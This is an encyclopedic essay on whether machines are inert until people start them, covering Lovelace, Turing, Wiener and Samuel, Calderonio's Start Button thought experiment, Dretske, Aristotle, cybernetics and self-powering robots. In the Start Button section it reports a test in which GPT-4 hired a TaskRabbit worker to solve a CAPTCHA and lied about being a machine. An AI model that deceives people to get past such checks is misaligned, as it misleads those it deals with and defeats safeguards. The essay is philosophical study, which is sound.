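# Is a machine inert until people start it? Agency, autonomy and what makes a system a self-directed agent

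## What does it mean to say that a machine is inert until people start it?

Machine agency is the capacity of an artificial system to act, rather than only be acted on. Philosophers, biologists and engineers have long disagreed about whether any machine has this capacity. The disagreement has become more practical now that companies sell AI systems that carry out long tasks with nobody watching each step. People who deny that machines have agency often argue that a machine is inert until people start it. On this view, because people build the machine, switch it on, supply its electricity and tell it what to do, whatever it appears to do is really something they do with it.

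A desktop computer that is off does nothing except run a small clock on a coin battery, and it will do nothing more for years if nobody touches it. When its owner presses the power button, current reaches the processor, which fetches its first instruction from an address the manufacturer chose. That instruction leads to others, which load the operating system, and the computer then waits for a key press. Suppose the owner has also set it to copy her files to a second disk at two every morning. The copying begins at two o'clock, while she is asleep. Someone who thinks machines are inert would still say that she started it, because she set the schedule and turned the computer on.

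Calling a machine inert until people start it can mean two things. The weaker claim is that a machine does nothing while it is off, which nobody disputes. The stronger claim is that even a running machine contributes nothing of its own and only passes along what people put into it, as a row of dominoes passes along a push. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) uses "inert" in the stronger sense, for systems that work through "predetermined cause-and-effect chains" and cannot adjust themselves or pursue their own aims. That description can fit a running system as well as a stopped one. The argument against machine agency needs the stronger claim, and the fact that people must start the machine serves as evidence for it.

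### Agents, actions and three kinds of autonomy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, in very general terms, as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. The definition depends on what it means to act. Philosophers usually explain this by contrasting things that merely happen to people with things they do, a contrast found in an older entry on action in the same encyclopedia. A man who slips on ice and a footballer who falls over to win a penalty might look the same on film, but only the footballer has done something. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that they raise it.

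On the standard conception in philosophy, a piece of behaviour usually counts as an action because it is intentional. The standard theory explains this by the mental states that cause the behaviour. A footballer's fall, for example, is an action if it is caused by his wish for a penalty and his belief that falling will win one. On this theory, a thing with no mental states is not an agent. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a rival view, that beings incapable of intentional action can show genuine agency. To avoid deciding the dispute in advance, "agent" here means only a system that acts, since people disagree about what more agency requires. Engineers call certain programs "AI agents", but the name doesn't settle whether those programs are agents.

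According to the newer Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action, the question of what makes something an action has different versions, depending on what one contrasts actions with. For machines, a further important contrast is between an agent's action and the movement of a tool the agent uses. When a carpenter drives a nail, the hammer's movement isn't accidental, as it would be if the hammer fell off a shelf, but the action is still the carpenter's. People who call machines inert generally regard them as tools like the hammer.

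"Automatic" and "autonomous" also mean different things. A washing machine is automatic because it fills, heats, turns and drains without anyone operating it, in an order its designer fixed. "Autonomous" comes from the Greek words for self and law, and people now use it for three quite different things.

A system has operational autonomy if, once started, it runs and chooses its steps without human intervention. Formosa and colleagues contrast a remote-controlled car, which needs a person to control every turn, with a self-driving car, which can find its way along different routes. The definition they borrow requires only that a computer follow a complex algorithm in response to its surroundings, "independently of real-time human input", so a self-driving car qualifies regardless of who switched it on or chose its destination.

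Self-government, the older philosophical sense, means acting on goals or principles that are one's own. According to Formosa and colleagues, theories of self-government set two kinds of conditions. A person's values must be authentic, meaning they did not come from manipulation or oppression. The person must also have certain competencies, including the ability to reflect critically on those values and adopt aims as a result. A man indoctrinated by a cult may cook, drive and raise funds all day without supervision and still not be self-governing in this sense.

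Biological autonomy belongs to organisms, which continuously produce and maintain themselves. A bacterium keeps its chemistry in balance by swimming towards nutrients and away from harmful substances, though it does not reflect on its values. A self-driving car does not produce its own parts, so it is not autonomous in this biological sense. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the car is autonomous and both be right, if they are using different senses of the word.

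Goal-directed behaviour changes with circumstances so as to bring about a certain result, as when a homing missile turns because its target has turned. A self-directed agent steers itself from within towards goals that are in some sense its own. The missile's behaviour is goal-directed, but that does not settle whether the missile is a self-directed agent, because hitting the target may not be its own goal in any sense.

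### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The claim that machines are inert is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. To head off exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". On her account, it could not come up with the orders itself. She still expected it to work out figures that nobody had yet worked out, and she explained how it could switch from one procedure to another when a specified condition arose.

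The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) discussed Lovelace's remark in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* as one of nine objections to the idea that machines might think. He first read it as a report that she had seen no evidence that the engine could think for itself, which does not show that it could not. The engine was also universal, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could mimic any other digital machine, including one that thinks for itself, if such a machine is possible.

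Turing then answered two variants of the objection. The first was that a machine never does anything really new. He asked who could be certain that his own original work had not simply grown out of what he had been taught. The second was that a machine never takes us by surprise. He answered that machines surprised him often, and he thought people overlook this because they assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anybody to learn enough from its replies to predict the answer to a new number. But surprise depends on what the observer knows, and a pair of dice can also surprise people. Turing expected his critic to object that the surprise came from a creative act of his own and was no credit to the machine. He replied only that being surprised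 by a man or a book takes the same creative act.

Later in the paper, Turing wrote that one could say a man injects an idea into the machine, which responds and then drops "into quiescence, like a piano string struck by a hammer". He compared this with an atomic pile. When a neutron enters a pile below a critical size, the disturbance it causes dies away; above that size, the disturbance can grow until it destroys the pile. He supposed that most human minds are subcritical, so that an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, while a few produce whole theories. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical. Both the string and the large pile need something from outside to start them, but the string falls quiet while the disturbance in the pile can keep growing. Turing admitted that such comparisons were not convincing arguments. His practical proposal was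 a machine that learns, whose teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Within ten years machines of that kind existed, in a small way. The best known played checkers, using a program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made checkers his main example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science* that May. The simplest kind of machine he described gives fixed weights to things like pieces gained and mobility, and picks the play with the highest total. A learning machine stops from time to time to review its past games, works out which weights would have gone best with winning, and plays on with those. After ten to twenty hours, he reported, it could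 become markedly better than its own programmer. He conceded that it could weigh only a fixed list of factors and was clumsy in the end game, but he still credited it with originality in its tactics and even in the way it weighted its strategy.

Wiener disputed the saying that "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it", and above all a conclusion that people drew from it, that they can correct a machine they made at any moment. He objected that people may be able in principle to understand any machine they make, but perhaps not until long after it has finished its task. If someone programs a bottle factory for maximum output, its owner may go bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. When a machine handles incoming data faster than people can follow, Wiener wrote, "we may not know, until too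 late, when to turn it off".

Samuel replied in the same journal in September, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces part of the reply, with cuts. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, that "it does not possess a will", and that, except for an occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". The intentions it seems to show "are the intentions of the human programmer, as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones derived from these by the programmer's rules. It can do nothing until somebody has instructed it how to proceed. To think otherwise, he wrote, is to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Samuel evidently expected his readers to reject both. Turing had been willing to consider the second. He compared looking for the real mind to peeling an onion, where each skin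 we remove is mechanical and there may be nothing inside the last one.

Wiener and Samuel were partly answering different questions. Wiener asked whether people can stay in control of a machine that outpaces them, which a machine can do without a will of its own. He assumed that people put the purpose into the machine, and worried that it might not be the purpose they really wanted. Samuel asked where a machine's intentions come from. A programmer could supply all of them and still fail to stop the machine in time.

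In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called artificial intelligence "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981) held the same view nearly two decades later, when he commented on an earlier, calmer paper in which Wiener described the dangers of the machine as those of human stupidity and "not those of an independent will". Samuel wrote that this conclusion was still valid and that Wiener's later fears were largely unjustified.

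### The argument and its five claims

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. No machine does anything until someone starts it.
2. No machine keeps running without energy from outside.
3. Every goal that a machine pursues is one that people gave it.
4. No machine is alive.
5. No machine has a mind.
6. Anything that acts on its own must start itself, power itself, have goals of its own, be alive and have a mind.
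7. Therefore no machine acts on its own.

The conclusion follows from premise 6 and any one of the first five premises, so the other four could be false. Premise 6 lists five requirements, and a machine that fails any of them does not act on its own. The argument therefore contains five arguments of the same form: machines lack some feature, acting on one's own requires that feature, so machines do not act on their own. Each depends on a fact about machines and a theoretical claim about agency. An opponent has to refute all five, but a defender who relies on only one has to say which, because a thing can have some of the features without the others. For example, a solar-powered weather station on an uninhabited island draws no power from people, yet it measures what they built it to measure. A bacterium is alive and, on most accounts, has no mind.

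The five claims also have different implications, because "on its own" can mean several things. If every machine needs a start, then no machine is the first link in the chain of events that includes its behaviour. That would support something close to Lovelace's view that machines originate nothing. It would not count against operational autonomy, which by definition concerns what happens after the start. The Start Button thought experiment is about whether it would rule out any richer kind of agency.

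A machine that depends on outside energy is not self-sufficient, because it does not keep itself going. Whoever controls the energy supply can stop it, though Wiener would add that they must know in time that they should.

The claim about goals bears on self-government. If people supply all of a machine's goals, and a goal that comes from someone else cannot be one's own, then a machine may pursue a result with great flexibility and still serve only its makers' purposes. This was Samuel's position, and Formosa and colleagues hold a version of it about current machine-learning systems, which in their view work "within the rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". The claim about goals could also support the conclusion that blame for what the machine does falls on the programmer, or else on the operator, meaning the person or organisation that sets it running.

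If machines are not alive, they lack biological autonomy. To conclude that they also lack agency, we need a biological account of agency, according to which only a thing that must keep itself in existence can have goals.

On the standard conception of action, a thing without mental states has no intentions and so performs no actions. If machines have no minds, every machine would then belong in the same category as a hammer. On the rival view, a machine without a mind could not act for reasons, but it could still have a simpler kind of agency, of the kind a bacterium may have. Formosa and colleagues, who deny on other grounds that current AI systems have agency, do not think that this basic form of agency requires consciousness.

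## Does needing to be started by someone else rule out agency?

Vincenzo Calderonio, who writes about AI and law, bases a thought experiment he calls the Start Button Problem on the claim that a machine needs someone to start it. He presents it in *A Basis for Human Responsibility in Artificial Intelligence Computation* (2025), a preprint that does not seem to have appeared in a journal or drawn a published reply, though Calderonio himself discusses the objections at some length.

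Calderonio begins with a test that researchers ran on GPT-4, a language model (a neural network trained to continue text). By his account, the model was told to get a CAPTCHA solved, a puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors. It found a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs, persuaded him to solve the puzzle and lied to him about being a machine. The instruction had not mentioned lying. Calderonio asks whether the lie was GPT-4's action and concludes that it was not an action at all.

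### The factory with one button

Imagine a car factory that runs without people, except that someone must press a start button to begin each production cycle. The robots then do everything from assembly to quality control, and they cannot stop until they have finished the car or failed to. In a normal cycle, they follow the programmed sequence and produce the car the designers intended. Calderonio thinks it is reasonable to hold the person who pressed the button responsible for that car, since there would be no car without the press.

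In another cycle the robots find that a part is missing. A conventional algorithm would halt, but these robots stand for machine learning, and they adapt by turning existing parts into a makeshift component that isn't in the blueprint. The car they finish works but differs significantly from the design. Calderonio accepts that the person at the button could neither foresee nor control this. He still denies that the robots decided to adapt, because their program made them adaptable from the beginning and the different car was just its output when the input included a missing part.

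Calderonio draws three conclusions from this. A program cannot start without a purpose from outside it. The factory is a program and not an agent, because it cannot oppose the pressing of the button. And when the factory adapts, it is executing the input in an unexpected way, which he does not count as acting. He says the same of GPT-4's lie, which was a path the program found towards the goal it was given.

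Because a factory that makes only cars may seem a poor model of general-purpose AI, Calderonio also imagines one that can make any object a person names when pressing the button. He thinks this changes nothing important, because someone must still press the button and name an object for every cycle. He adds that a self-driving car goes nowhere until someone gives it a destination. In all these cases, pressing the button both starts the machine and sets its goal.

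Calderonio admits in a footnote that GPT-4o, a later model, partly generated the thought experiment when he asked it for a suggestion. He treats this as another example of the problem, since the model would have proposed nothing without his prompt. He asks whether he should count as the only author, and his own theory implies that he should.

### Can the factory refuse?

One objection is that people respond to triggers too. A doctor's hammer makes a patient's knee jerk, and an alarm clock gets people out of bed, yet we regard people as agents. Calderonio grants that a triggered system can be autonomous, and even that his robots are autonomous within their own space. But he thinks people differ because they can inhibit a response or change their purpose after the stimulus. Someone who hears the alarm can decide to skip work and go back to sleep, whereas the factory, once somebody has pressed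 its button, can only work towards building a car.

This reply depends on the power to refuse, so a critic might propose adding that power. A programmer could make the system disregard some of its instructions at random. Calderonio answers that the will opposing the instruction would then be the programmer's. He says the same of systems that designers train or program to refuse unethical requests, since the refusal carries out the designers' criteria.

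Another objection comes from Alan Chan and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that a person can delegate a goal to an AI system without saying how to reach it, and that the system has agency to the extent that it works out how. Calderonio replies that delegation needs someone who accepts the task. He cites Italian law, under which a delegation of functions is legally valid only if the delegate accepts it. A factory cannot accept or decline a task, so the person who presses the button only activates it.

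Calderonio also says that a person still supplies the final goal when a large model shows emergent abilities that nobody programmed into it. In his view, the novelty appears only in the intermediate steps, such as the lie or the makeshift part.

Parents bring a child into existence without its consent and for years choose much of what it does. If the power to refuse is what matters, a two-year-old has plenty of it, but she can refuse only particular demands, such as putting on shoes, and could not have refused to be born. Calderonio compares the factory's inability to refuse being started with a person's ability to refuse something that happens long after her birth. It would be fairer to compare that ability with what the factory can do about events while it is running.

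Calderonio replies that every input to a machine is a start button, so even in mid-cycle it can only react. He concludes that a machine that does as it is told could not have refused, and he attributes any refusal to whoever programmed it. No behaviour could then count as the machine's own, so asking whether it can refuse no longer helps to tell whether it is an agent. He needs to explain when a refusal belongs to the one who refuses. He says that human refusals come from people's own volition, but that is a claim about minds and goals, not about whether something has to be started.

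Some engineers separate the trigger from the response. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a paper on the design of AI agents (programs that run a model in a loop with tools to carry out tasks), describes an "activation gate" between the two. When a trigger fires, the system first weighs the situation against its commitments, its authority and its own uncertainty. It may then act, ask, wait or deliberately do nothing. Calderonio could say that the gate is just more programming. But a system with such a gate is at least not compelled to act on every trigger, as his factory is.

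### What the button explains

In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (Dretske, 2004), the philosopher Fred Dretske describes two kinds of cause, a distinction that helps to separate the button's two roles. A triggering cause is the event that sets off an effect. A structuring cause is what makes that trigger produce that effect. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

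Dretske had developed the idea in his book *Explaining Behavior* (1988), and Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates it with the thermostat in his house. When the temperature drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit, the thermostat turns on the heater. The drop in temperature is the trigger, but to explain why the thermostat turns on the heater and not the washing machine, we have to go back to the person who connected it.

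In Calderonio's original car factory, the press of the button explains when the robots start building, while the engineers' work explains why they build a car. If a cat walked across the button, the factory would build the same car, even though the cat had no purpose that involved cars. The press therefore supplies no purpose, because the purpose is already in the design. In the factory that can make anything, the order does supply a purpose, because it determines what the robots will make as well as when they start, but it leaves open how they will make it.

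The gap in the production line triggered the makeshift part. The earlier button press explains only why the robots were running when they reached the gap. Calderonio would count the gap as another start button, but that changes the claim from "a person must start the machine" to "something must trigger each thing the machine does", which is probably true of people too.

None of this makes the factory an agent. People are responsible for the thermostat's structure even when the weather triggers it, and few would call a thermostat an agent. Dretske thought that action requires learning. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) sets out Dretske's conditions. The system must have an internal state that correlates with some feature of its surroundings, it must learn to produce a certain behaviour when in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation. A bird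 that comes to eat red pellets because they taste good meets these conditions. It has a visual state that occurs when red pellets are in view, and the reward connects that state to pecking. A thermostat fails them because somebody else connected its internal state to its behaviour, and it learned nothing.

These conditions include no requirement about who started the system, or whether anyone did. Some machines also meet them. Butlin argues that AlexNet, a neural network trained to sort pictures into a thousand categories, meets all three, and he takes this as a reason to require more, because AlexNet pursues no goal. Dretske would have disagreed that AlexNet meets them, since he wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because nothing can be both artificial and a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising because Dretske mentions learning in artificial networks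 in his own book.

Dretske's wider theory, on which a person's reasons are structuring causes of her behaviour, has met serious objections. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports a common one: Dretske explained why a type of mental state causes a type of movement, but his critics wanted to know how it causes a particular movement on a particular occasion. Another objection, from Ludwig, is that the theory makes reasons depend on a person's learning history. He thinks that if someone had come into existence five minutes ago, we would still be comfortable explaining what she does by her reasons, even though she has no such history.

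These objections don't undermine the distinction between triggers and structure, since it does not depend on the theory of reasons. But Ludwig's example is also a problem for Calderonio. If the five-minute-old person acts for reasons, it should make no difference whether she appeared by chance or because somebody pressed a button. Dretske would probably deny that she has reasons yet, and anyone who thinks that history is essential to agency will agree with him. But she would then be missing a history of learning, which a machine that someone else started could have.

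### Do animals start themselves?

The argument rests on the idea that living things don't need anyone to start them. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, describe a common view that organisms' inner organisation lets them act independently of their surroundings, take the initiative and move themselves. Talbott (2016), an advocate of this contrast between organisms and machines, writes in the essay *Of Machines, Organisms, and Agency* that a machine "rolls along" within constraints that its builders set at the beginning, while an organism does not simply carry forward its initial conditions.

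In the last book of his *Physics*, Aristotle tried to show that all motion depends in the end on a first mover that nothing else moves. Animals looked like a counterexample, because an animal lying still can get up without anything pushing it. He agreed that animals, unlike stones, move themselves, since a thing that can make itself walk can also make itself not walk, while a falling stone cannot stop itself. This is close to Calderonio's test of refusal, which came about 2,300 years later. Aristotle explained self-motion by dividing the animal into a part that causes the movement and a part that undergoes it, so that no single thing both causes and undergoes movement in the same respect.

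Aristotle then conceded that an animal that seems to be at rest always has something moving inside it, and that its surroundings cause much of that movement. After eating, for example, an animal sleeps while it digests and wakes when the food has spread through its body. Changes like these can stir thought or desire, which then moves the whole animal. He concluded that animals are not absolute beginnings of motion, but he did not conclude that they never move themselves. In his example of a man using a stick to move a stone, he traced the movement back from the stick to the hand and from the hand to the man, and stopped there, even though outside causes such as food also act on the man.

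Some philosophers think that a true agent must be an absolute beginning. Roderick Chisholm argued in 1964 that when a person acts freely, she causes something to happen and no earlier event causes her to do so, which makes her a small version of Aristotle's unmoved mover. If he is right about people, and if earlier events cause everything that machines do, then machines do not act in his sense. This is probably the best support available for the argument that machines are not agents because someone else has to start them. But Chisholm's condition does not depend on who or what does the starting. A computer that came together by accident and switched itself on would still fail it, because earlier events would cause everything the computer did. A person woken by an alarm would meet it, provided that the alarm did not cause her decision to get up.

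An organism can also be described as a process that has never stopped. Every cell comes from an earlier living cell, so nobody switches a living thing on. Most machines differ in this respect, but it is hard to see why the difference should matter to whether something acts. A server that has run without a break since 2010 is no more of an agent than one switched on this morning. Human development can also be paused. Fertility clinics freeze embryos, sometimes for many years, at temperatures where their chemistry practically stops, and a technician later decides when to thaw one. A woman who began life this way depended on someone else's decision to restart her development, and nobody thinks she is any less of an agent because of it.

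### Four cases

Cases with a clear start make it easier to examine how much the trigger explains. The vacuum cleaner in the table comes from *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025). It learns a map of the room by wandering around it, sets off periodically to check how much dust is on the floor, and turns itself on or off as the amount of dust changes.

| Case | What triggered the behaviour | What determined what followed | Where people's decisions come in |
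|---|---|---|---|
| A thrown stone | The throw | The speed and angle of the throw, gravity, the air, and the stone's weight and shape | Someone decided to throw it |
| A person woken by an alarm | The ringing | Her plans, her habits, how tired she is and what she decides | She, or someone else, set the alarm |
| A robot vacuum that starts itself | The time for its next check, then a dust reading | Its design, the map it has learned, and the dust and furniture it meets | Engineers designed it and an owner set it up |
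| A program that starts others | A person's command for the first program; for each later one, a condition that the first program detects | The code of each program and the state of the computer at the time | Someone wrote the programs and started the first |

One test is to keep the trigger the same and change the thing it acts on. Ten similar stones thrown the same way will land in about the same place, because the throw almost entirely determines where they go. The same alarm in ten bedrooms will get some people up, while others will hit snooze. The vacuum falls somewhere in between. It can't choose not to clean, but two identical machines started at the same moment will take different routes if they have learned different rooms.

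Chai and Railton see little reason to deny the vacuum "some title to being an agent", so long as we keep its limits in mind. They treat agency as a set of capacities that come in degrees: representing the surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, choosing, planning, learning, and doing all of this more or less without outside control. The vacuum has several of these to a small degree. A grain of sand tossed about by a current may trace a similar path, but it has none of them. The vacuum's ability to start itself is only a small part of its claim to agency. A motion-sensitive light also comes on without anyone pressing a switch, and Chai and Railton think we would credit it with very little agency.

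Suppose the vacuum's timer and dust sensor both fail, so its owner presses a button whenever she thinks the floor looks dirty. The machine still uses its map and finds its way round the chairs. It has lost some independence because it no longer starts cleaning on its own. But if it was a very simple agent before the failure, it would be strange to say that it no longer is one.

Programs often start other programs. On a Linux computer, the core of the operating system launches one program at startup, and that program directly or indirectly launches nearly all the others. AI agents can also hand tasks to one another. A person might start a monitoring program in January, and in June it might launch another program because a disk has filled up. By then she may have forgotten that she installed the monitoring program. The second program needed a person only in the sense that she had started the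 first one months earlier.

Calderonio would trace the chain back to her and stop. But her decision to install the program also has a history, including the colleague who recommended it and the parents who had her. There may be a good reason to stop at her, because she may be the first in the chain who could understand what she was doing or who had purposes of her own. But the program's need to be started by someone else cannot be that reason, since she also needed other people to start her.

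### From "needs a trigger" to "does not act"

Calderonio is right that a human decision lies somewhere in the history of his factory, and as far as anyone knows, the same is true of every machine in use today. The factory would have built nothing if no one had started it, and GPT-4 would not have lied to the worker without an instruction. This matters a great deal for his main purpose of keeping people answerable for what their machines do.

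A machine that someone else had to start may still have done something itself. An event can still be an action even if it could not have happened without another event. A person cannot accept a marriage proposal until someone makes one, and a tennis player cannot return a serve until her opponent serves, but accepting the proposal and returning the serve are still their own actions.

Calderonio needs a further premise to get from "it needed a start" to "it did not act". He states one near the end of his discussion of delegation, where he says that behaviour counts as an action only if it expresses a purpose that the agent determined for itself. That may be true, but it would mean that a factory that switched itself on every morning to build the cars its designers wanted would still not be acting, while a man who stayed in bed until somebody called him, and then got up for his own reasons,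 would be.

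## Does it matter where a machine's energy comes from?

Starting a machine takes a moment, but the machine needs power for as long as it runs. Someone who gives up the claim that a machine is inert until people start it can still say that it only moves because people keep supplying it with electricity.

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was not a success, according to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it set Wiener thinking about purpose. He and Bigelow then wrote a seven-page paper about energy and behaviour with the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed a way to classify what an object does without looking inside it.

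### Active, purposeful, guided, predictive

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defines behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. That covers almost everything, so the paper divides behaviour into kinds, starting with where the energy comes from. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for what it does on that occasion, and passive if it does not. A thrown stone's behaviour is passive, because all its energy comes from the throw. An active object can store energy from outside, as long as the input does not drive the output directly. A battery-powered toy car is active even if somebody charged it the night before, and so is a child who runs about after breakfast.

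The test's implications are less clear for a machine that runs straight from the mains. Read strictly, it makes a laptop passive when plugged in and active when running on its battery, even if the program is the same. A language model in a data centre would become active for a few minutes during a power cut, while it ran on backup batteries. Rosenblueth and colleagues may have been thinking only of the input that triggers a particular reaction, such as a key press, which supplies almost none of the energy for what follows. On that reading, the test counts the plugged-in laptop as active, but also an electric doorbell.

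They called active behaviour purposeful only if we can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event. Many machines fail this test. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it is not heading for any final condition. People can use a gun for a definite purpose, but it works the same way when they fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo passes, because reaching the target is part of how it works.

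The torpedo relies on negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls the behaviour. If the torpedo points to the left of a ship, the error makes it turn right, and it stops turning when the error is gone. Rosenblueth and colleagues used "feedback" in this sense, but engineers sometimes use the word for any arrangement that returns part of a machine's output to it as input, as in an amplifier where the returned signal adds to the original one. A snake striking at a frog doesn't use negative feedback, because the strike is over before information about the frog's movement could get from the snake's eyes to its muscles.

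Feedback can also go wrong. A machine that steers towards a moving light may overshoot, correct too much and swing more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow compared this to what happens in patients with damage to the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. Such a patient looks normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water, his hand swings further and further as it nears his mouth, and the water spills.

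Some behaviour that uses feedback is also predictive. A cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be, whereas an amoeba just follows whatever it is reacting to. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires two predictions, one for the target and one for the stone. The three men knew of both predictive and non-predictive machines, and they thought that the broad classes of behaviour were the same in machines and organisms. They found deep differences in how the two work inside. For example, machines can usually release energy quickly, whereas in organisms energy is spread more evenly and moves less freely. But these differences did not affect their classification, which was based on what an object does.

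### The gliding bird

Rosenblueth and colleagues classed a bird's soaring flight as passive, since the energy stays in the air and the bird only controls it. They divided only active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless. Oddly, then, a vulture circling on rising air in search of a carcass doesn't count as purposeful until it flaps its wings. They admitted that each of their divisions picked out one feature arbitrarily and left an "amorphous remainder".

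In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde use a gliding bird to argue that we cannot identify actions by asking who supplied the energy. Being pushed along by the wind is not usually an action, but a gliding bird moves its wings slightly to use the wind to get where it is going. These movements take a little of the bird's energy and seem to cause the flight, but they do so because of what they control, since the wind supplies nearly all the energy.

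Supplying the energy for a movement is neither necessary nor sufficient for acting. Gravity powers the descent whether someone dives off a cliff or falls off it, but only the diver has acted. In a Parkinson's tremor, the patient's own body powers the movement, yet the tremor is not something she does.

Barandiaran and colleagues suggest instead that an agent changes the terms on which it and its surroundings affect each other. They put this into three equations, which look like this in a slightly simplified form:

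- dS/dt = F(S, E)
- dE/dt = G(S, E)
- Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the agent and E is the state of its environment. In the first two equations, each changes in a way that depends on both, so these equations don't distinguish the agent from the environment. In the third, p stands for some of the conditions that shape F and G, and the agent's state changes p for a limited time. Before the dive, the conditions include solid ground under the diver's feet. She changes them by pushing off with her leg muscles, which puts her in free fall. The environment could also change the conditions, if the cliff gave way, but it does not do so systematically. One weakness of the account, which its authors concede, is that the person who builds the model often decides whether something counts as a condition or as another variable.

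A machine could pass this test while running on energy from outside itself, or on very little energy. For example, a small boat could cross a lake by adjusting its own sail and rudder. The wind would move it, as the wind moves the bird, and a tiny battery would be enough for the adjustments. Barandiaran and colleagues would still ask whether the boat maintains itself as an individual and follows norms of its own, but giving it an engine would not meet either condition.

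### Kauffman's work cycle

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman gives energy a larger role. He thinks a bacterium swimming towards sugar is acting on its own behalf, even though it is just a physical system, and he asks what such a system must be like to do that. In *Molecular autonomous agents*, Kauffman (2003) tentatively answers that it must be able to reproduce itself and perform at least one thermodynamic work cycle.

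In an engine, hot gas expands and pushes a piston out on its own, but something has to push the piston back before the next stroke. A work cycle links these two processes so that they can repeat. Kauffman imagines running an ideal engine by hand, pulling its cylinder against a hot body and pushing it against a cold one at the right moments. In a real engine, gears and other parts do this job.

Kauffman also borrows the chemist Peter Atkins's definition of work as the constrained release of energy. Without a cylinder, the hot gas would spread out in every direction and push nothing in particular. But somebody had to do work to make the cylinder. Kauffman says it usually takes constraints to get work out of energy, and work to make those constraints.

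A cell spends energy on building a membrane and enzymes. These act as constraints, steering later reactions so that the energy they release does something useful, such as opening a channel in the membrane. Some of that energy goes into building more constraints, until the cell has produced a rough copy of itself. Kauffman adds this self-construction to the energy test of 1943. Every system that runs gets its energy from somewhere, but an engine needs people to build the parts that put the energy to use, while a cell builds those parts itself.

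A car engine performs thousands of work cycles a minute, so Kauffman's definition excludes machines like it mainly by requiring agents to reproduce. That requirement seems too strict for whole animals. Mules are almost always sterile, but it would be strange to conclude that they don't act on their own behalf. This might not trouble Kauffman, because he thinks definitions are useful or useless rather than true or false, and he designed his with free-living cells in mind.

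Kauffman accepts that an agent needs outside energy, because a system in equilibrium with its surroundings cannot perform a work cycle. His imaginary agent, made of short pieces of DNA coupled to a molecular motor, takes in light and even shorter pieces of DNA. He also thinks an agent can be artificial. In a talk published later that year, *The Adjacent Possible*, Kauffman (2003) predicted that people would make such agents within perhaps ten to twenty years.

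### A person runs on about 97 watts

People also live on outside energy. An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in about 8.4 million joules. Spread over the 86,400 seconds in a day, that is about 97 watts, roughly as much as a 100-watt incandescent bulb uses. Plants captured that energy from sunlight, and if she lives in a city, other people grew the food and brought it to her.

A person can go out and get her own lunch, while most machines need somebody to plug them in, but this difference cannot be what makes her an agent. A hospital patient fed through a tube receives her energy as passively as a phone on a charger, yet she may still spend the afternoon writing letters of complaint to the hospital's management.

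If needing outside energy ruled out agency, no living thing would be an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues come close to the opposite view. They think organisms have to act because they are fragile and always need matter and energy from outside, so sooner or later each must look for more.

### Machines that find their own supply

Some machines have also sought out their own energy. William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built two small robots between 1948 and 1949, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. Each had a light sensor, a touch sensor and two vacuum tubes, which he compared to a brain with two cells. Holland explains in *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003) that a tortoise wandered until it saw a light, moved towards it, and turned away if the light became too bright. A hutch on the floor held a lamp and a battery charger. Walter intended a weak battery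 to make the circuit less sensitive, so that the bright lamp would no longer drive the tortoise away and it would go in to recharge.

It is hard to tell how well this worked. A BBC newsreel from around 1950 shows Elsie heading straight for her hutch, but Holland thinks someone had almost certainly disabled her steering for the shot. The first two tortoises were unreliable and needed frequent attention, according to the University of the West of England's *Grey Walter Online Archive*. In notes from about 1960, Walter wrote that his tortoise was "not a passive machine like a typewriter or an electronic computer", which wait for a human being to operate them, but he also explained that it starts exploring when somebody pushes the lever at the back.

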